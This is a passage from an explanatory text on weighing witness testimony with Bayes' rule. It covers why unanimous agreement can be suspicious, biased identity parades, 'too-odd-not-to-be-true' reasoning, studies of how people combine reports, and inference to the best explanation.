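(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.2)

| Bystanders, all saying yes | Likelihood ratio if they are certainly independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of one source | Credence that the driver ran the light | Credence that they are repeating one source |
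|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 16 | 13.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 29.9 | 77% | 19% |
| 4 | 256 | 37.3 | 81% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 34.1 | 79% | 29% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 28.7 | 76% | 34% |
| 10 | 1 million | 14.2 | 61% | 56% |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 5.1 | 36% | 92% |

The last two columns use the 10% prior. Your credence is highest after four bystanders, and twenty leave you only slightly more confident than one does.

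The false-report rate can't drop below 1%, because there is a 5% chance that everyone is repeating a single source and a 20% chance that this source is wrong. With four bystanders it is already 1.15%, so more agreement hardly lowers it. The true-report rate keeps falling, because even if the driver ran the light, each independent bystander has a 20% chance of saying no, and ten of them would all say yes only 11% of the time. People repeating a single source always agree. So the more bystanders agree, the more likely it is that you have heard only one report, and the ratio of the true-report rate to the false-report rate falls back towards 4, its value for one witness.

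A dissenting witness can therefore strengthen the case. If nine bystanders say yes and one says no, they can't all be repeating the same source, so the likelihood ratio is 4⁸, or 65,536, compared with 14.2 if all ten say yes. This reasoning fails if whoever made up the story thought to include a dissenter.

The drop also depends on having asked everybody. If the cyclist's lawyer questioned 50 bystanders and called only the ten who said yes, their agreement reflects only how he chose them. The drop depends, too, on honest witnesses often being mistaken. If every independent bystander were certain to say yes when the driver had run the light, the ratio would climb towards 100 without falling.

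Computer tests for prime numbers show this second pattern. The Rabin–Miller test always passes a prime and passes any other number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 passes should leave a chance of error of no more than 2⁻¹²⁸. But in *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) estimated that the chance of a memory fault making the program pass every number is about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated error. More passes never count against the number being prime, but they can't reduce the chance of error below the chance of such a fault.

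### Identity parades

Gunn and colleagues' main example is the identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people that includes the suspect. They took their figures from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the row, 48% of witnesses failed to identify him. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody. They assumed that this 80% chose at random among six people, so any given witness had a 13.3% chance of picking an innocent suspect.

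They then allowed for a small chance that the parade is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out or the police steer witnesses towards him. In a biased parade, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. The table shows the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect, starting from a prior of 50%.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Parade certainly fair | 1 in 10,000 parades biased | 1 in 100 parades biased |
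|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 13 | almost 100% | 90% | 52% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt is highest when three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability is highest when five agree, and ten witnesses are less convincing than three. In a fair parade, each witness recognises a guilty man only 52% of the time, so thirteen witnesses would all identify him about once in 5,000 parades, compared with one in four if the parade is biased.

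Gunn and colleagues suspect that real parades are biased more often than 1% of the time. But they assume that a parade is biased for every witness or for none, and acknowledge that the police might run it fairly for some witnesses and not others. If each witness saw a separate parade with its own independent 1% chance of bias, each identification would have a ratio of 3.7, and the ratios would multiply. Police can therefore make agreement much more informative by showing each witness a different row of people, in parades run by officers who don't know who the suspect is.

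The decline is also not always permanent. Gunn and colleagues point out, in a similar example about where a Roman pot was made, that a biased test may still carry a little information. If witnesses at a biased parade were slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, the probability of guilt would fall at first and then slowly rise as more of them picked him.

Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law. In ordinary capital cases, 23 judges from the Sanhedrin, the supreme court, acquitted any defendant they unanimously found guilty. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The researchers calculate the probability of guilt by assuming that half of defendants are guilty and that each judge condemns 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones,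 but 95% of both in the 1% of trials that are biased. Guilt is then 99.98% probable with 18 votes to condemn, 79% with 22, and 59% with 23.

The exact percentages mean little, as Gunn and colleagues accept, because judges discuss a case before they vote. The model also leaves out an innocent reason for unanimity, which is that in some trials the evidence is so strong that every competent judge will condemn the defendant. The same applies at the junction if the light had been red for ten seconds in full view of everyone. If you know a fact would have been obvious to all the witnesses, you should expect them to agree, so their agreement is much less suspicious.

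### When an odd report is more believable

When several independent witnesses give the same implausible report, you can end up more confident in it than you would have been if they had agreed on a plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

Suppose one person in a group of equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses each name a suspect. Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing who did it, and otherwise names a suspect at random. The larger the group, the lower the prior probability that the person they both name is guilty.

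| Suspects | Prior for the person named | Credence after one witness | Credence after two who agree | The same, with a 5% chance that one copied the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 93% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 99.9% | 91% |

With two suspects, two witnesses who are guessing will often name the same innocent person. With 100 suspects, the chance that both witnesses name a particular innocent person is one in 40,000, so the best explanation for their agreement is that they know who did it. Going from two suspects to 100 divides each suspect's prior probability of guilt by 50, but it divides the chance of this false agreement by 2,500.

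Oddness helps only if mistaken witnesses have many wrong answers to choose from. The bystanders at the junction can only say yes or no, so two who say yes raise a 10% prior to 64% but a 1% prior to only 14%. Oddness also helps much less if the witnesses might not be independent. In the last column, a slight chance of copying removes nearly all the advantage of having 1,000 suspects, because a witness who copies a name will match it however odd the name is.

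Bovens and Hartmann's result doesn't contradict Gunn and colleagues'. In Bovens and Hartmann's cases, independent witnesses who don't know the truth are unlikely to give the same wrong answer, whereas a biased identity parade leads all the witnesses to the same wrong answer.

Philosophers discussed the effect in a dispute over L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroboration. Erik Olsson criticised the account, and Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues defended it in *Too odd (not) to be true* (2002), where they also improved Olsson's model. Olsson welcomed some of the improvements but thought the defence had failed. The table suggests that a simple rule such as "the odder the better" would be wrong even for independent witnesses, since two agreeing witnesses bring you to 89% with three suspects, slightly less than with two suspects.

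An odd report can damage a witness's credibility, which can then recover if someone else confirms the report. McGrew returns to the loaded lottery, in which ticket 1 has a 75% chance of winning and 99 other tickets share the rest. The witness has a personal interest in ticket 1 but says that ticket 2 won. Her report lowers the probability that she is telling the truth from 82.5% to 56%. If an independent witness who is truthful 75% of the time also names ticket 2, the probability that both are right is 99.7%. McGrew warns against dismissing the first witness to report something unexpected, because if each new witness were dismissed in the same way, the evidence from their reports could never accumulate.

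### How people combine witnesses

In everyday life people combine reports without a formula, and experiments suggest that many do it badly. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 Americans to imagine managing a business from which petty cash had gone missing. Any of five employees might report a theft. If there had been one, Chris would report it 95% of the time, and Alan, Brad, David and Edward would each report it 15% of the time. If there had been no theft, each of the five would still report one 10% of the time. Chris's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and the others' reports each have a ratio of 1.5.

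Participants ranked five combinations of reports from most to least convincing.

| Who reports a theft | Likelihood ratio | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Chris and Alan | 14.25 | 8 |
| Chris | 9.5 | 22 |
| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 5.1 | 29 |
| Brad and David | 2.25 | 1 |
| Edward | 1.5 | 0 |

Only five people got the whole order right, although participants' average confidence in their rankings was 82%. Many seem to have considered either the number of witnesses or the quality of the best one, but not both. The 29 who put the four weak witnesses first were mostly counting, and 19 participants put Chris alone in last place. Others thought Alan's weaker report made Chris's less convincing. Phillips and colleagues suggest that these people may have averaged the two witnesses when they should have added Alan's evidence to Chris's.

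In a 2025 paper with the same main title, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch made the task easier. They started with a 50% probability of theft and gave another 60 participants the reports one at a time. After each additional report, participants said whether theft was now more likely, less likely or equally likely, and then estimated its probability.

| Reports heard so far | Probability by Bayes' rule | Participants' median estimate |
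|---|---|---|
| Chris | 90% | 89.5% |
| Chris and Alan | 93% | 90% |
| Chris, Alan and Brad | 96% | 90% |
| Edward | 60% | 55% |
| Edward and David | 69% | 62% |
| Edward, David and Brad | 77% | 67.5% |

Each additional report should have made a theft more likely, but at each stage only 47% to 57% of participants said it did. Most of the others said it made no difference. Only 19 of the 60 answered correctly at all four stages. Participants who answered correctly also tended to give accurate estimates, except after Chris, Alan and Brad had all reported, when they raised their estimates too little.

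Those who saw no difference might have suspected that Alan was repeating what Chris had told him. Goldman's formula would then support their answer, but the 2018 study had described the witnesses as independent. Some people may also have misread a 15% hit rate to mean that Alan is usually wrong. That misreading can't be the whole explanation, because most participants in 2018 ranked four such witnesses above two, and two above one.

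People do better at recognising that some witnesses deserve more weight than others. In *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues compared people's ratings of a defendant's guilt with a Bayesian model that treats a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as separate factors. The model accounted for 87% of the variation in ratings in a study of 101 people and 70% in a study of 102. This close fit shows that ratings rise and fall roughly when they should, but it doesn't rule out errors like those Phillips and colleagues found.

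### Inference to the best explanation

Jurors rarely have likelihoods to multiply, so some philosophers and legal scholars recommend inference to the best explanation, which is closer to ordinary reasoning. You ask why the witness is saying this and compare the possible answers. If a witness says the robber wore a red shirt, she may have seen him clearly, misremembered because of stress, or lied to frame somebody. The more plausible the explanations on which her statement is false, the less you should rely on it.

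The method works best with detailed explanations, because they make predictions you can test. "The witness is lying" is hard to check, but if you suspect that he is lying about having been at home because he was at the crime scene, you can look for his fingerprints there or ask his neighbours.

Suppose two convicted smugglers testify, in exchange for shorter sentences, that the defendant often carried drugs across the border with them. The prosecution points out that their stories agree. The defence replies that the stories agree too well for events from years ago, and that the witnesses matched their accounts to each other and to the case file. The prosecution then shows that the witnesses also gave correct details that were not in the file. The defence answers that these details were easy to guess.

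Each of these moves changes a likelihood. Suppose truthful witnesses would give such details 60% of the time, and witnesses who had rehearsed a story would get them right only 5% of the time. The details then have a likelihood ratio of 12. If the defence shows that a rehearsed witness could have guessed them 40% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5. Comparing explanations is therefore a way to estimate the true-report and false-report rates, and can be used together with Bayes' rule. But Bayes' rule doesn't help us think of the explanations, which is often the hardest part.

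The two methods can conflict if you then accept the best explanation as true. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that the smugglers are telling the truth, a 35% chance that they rehearsed a story to get shorter sentences, and a 25% chance that they are protecting the real accomplice. Telling the truth is the best single explanation, but their accusation is probably false.

Comparing only a few explanations can also introduce errors. People tend to ignore the possibility that an unreliable witness is right by luck. This hardly matters when the witness picks one of 100 suspects, but it does when the answer is yes or no. If a witness has a 50% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses, his yes has a likelihood ratio of 3, and leaving out lucky guesses lowers it to 2. You may also fail to think of the right explanation, such as a biased identity parade, and a Bayesian who has left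 it out of the false-report rate will make the same mistake.

Goldman recommends a similar inference to laypeople who can't follow an expert's argument. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent never manages to, the best explanation may be that she knows more. But he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. If you know a speaker was coached, you should give her smooth performance less weight.
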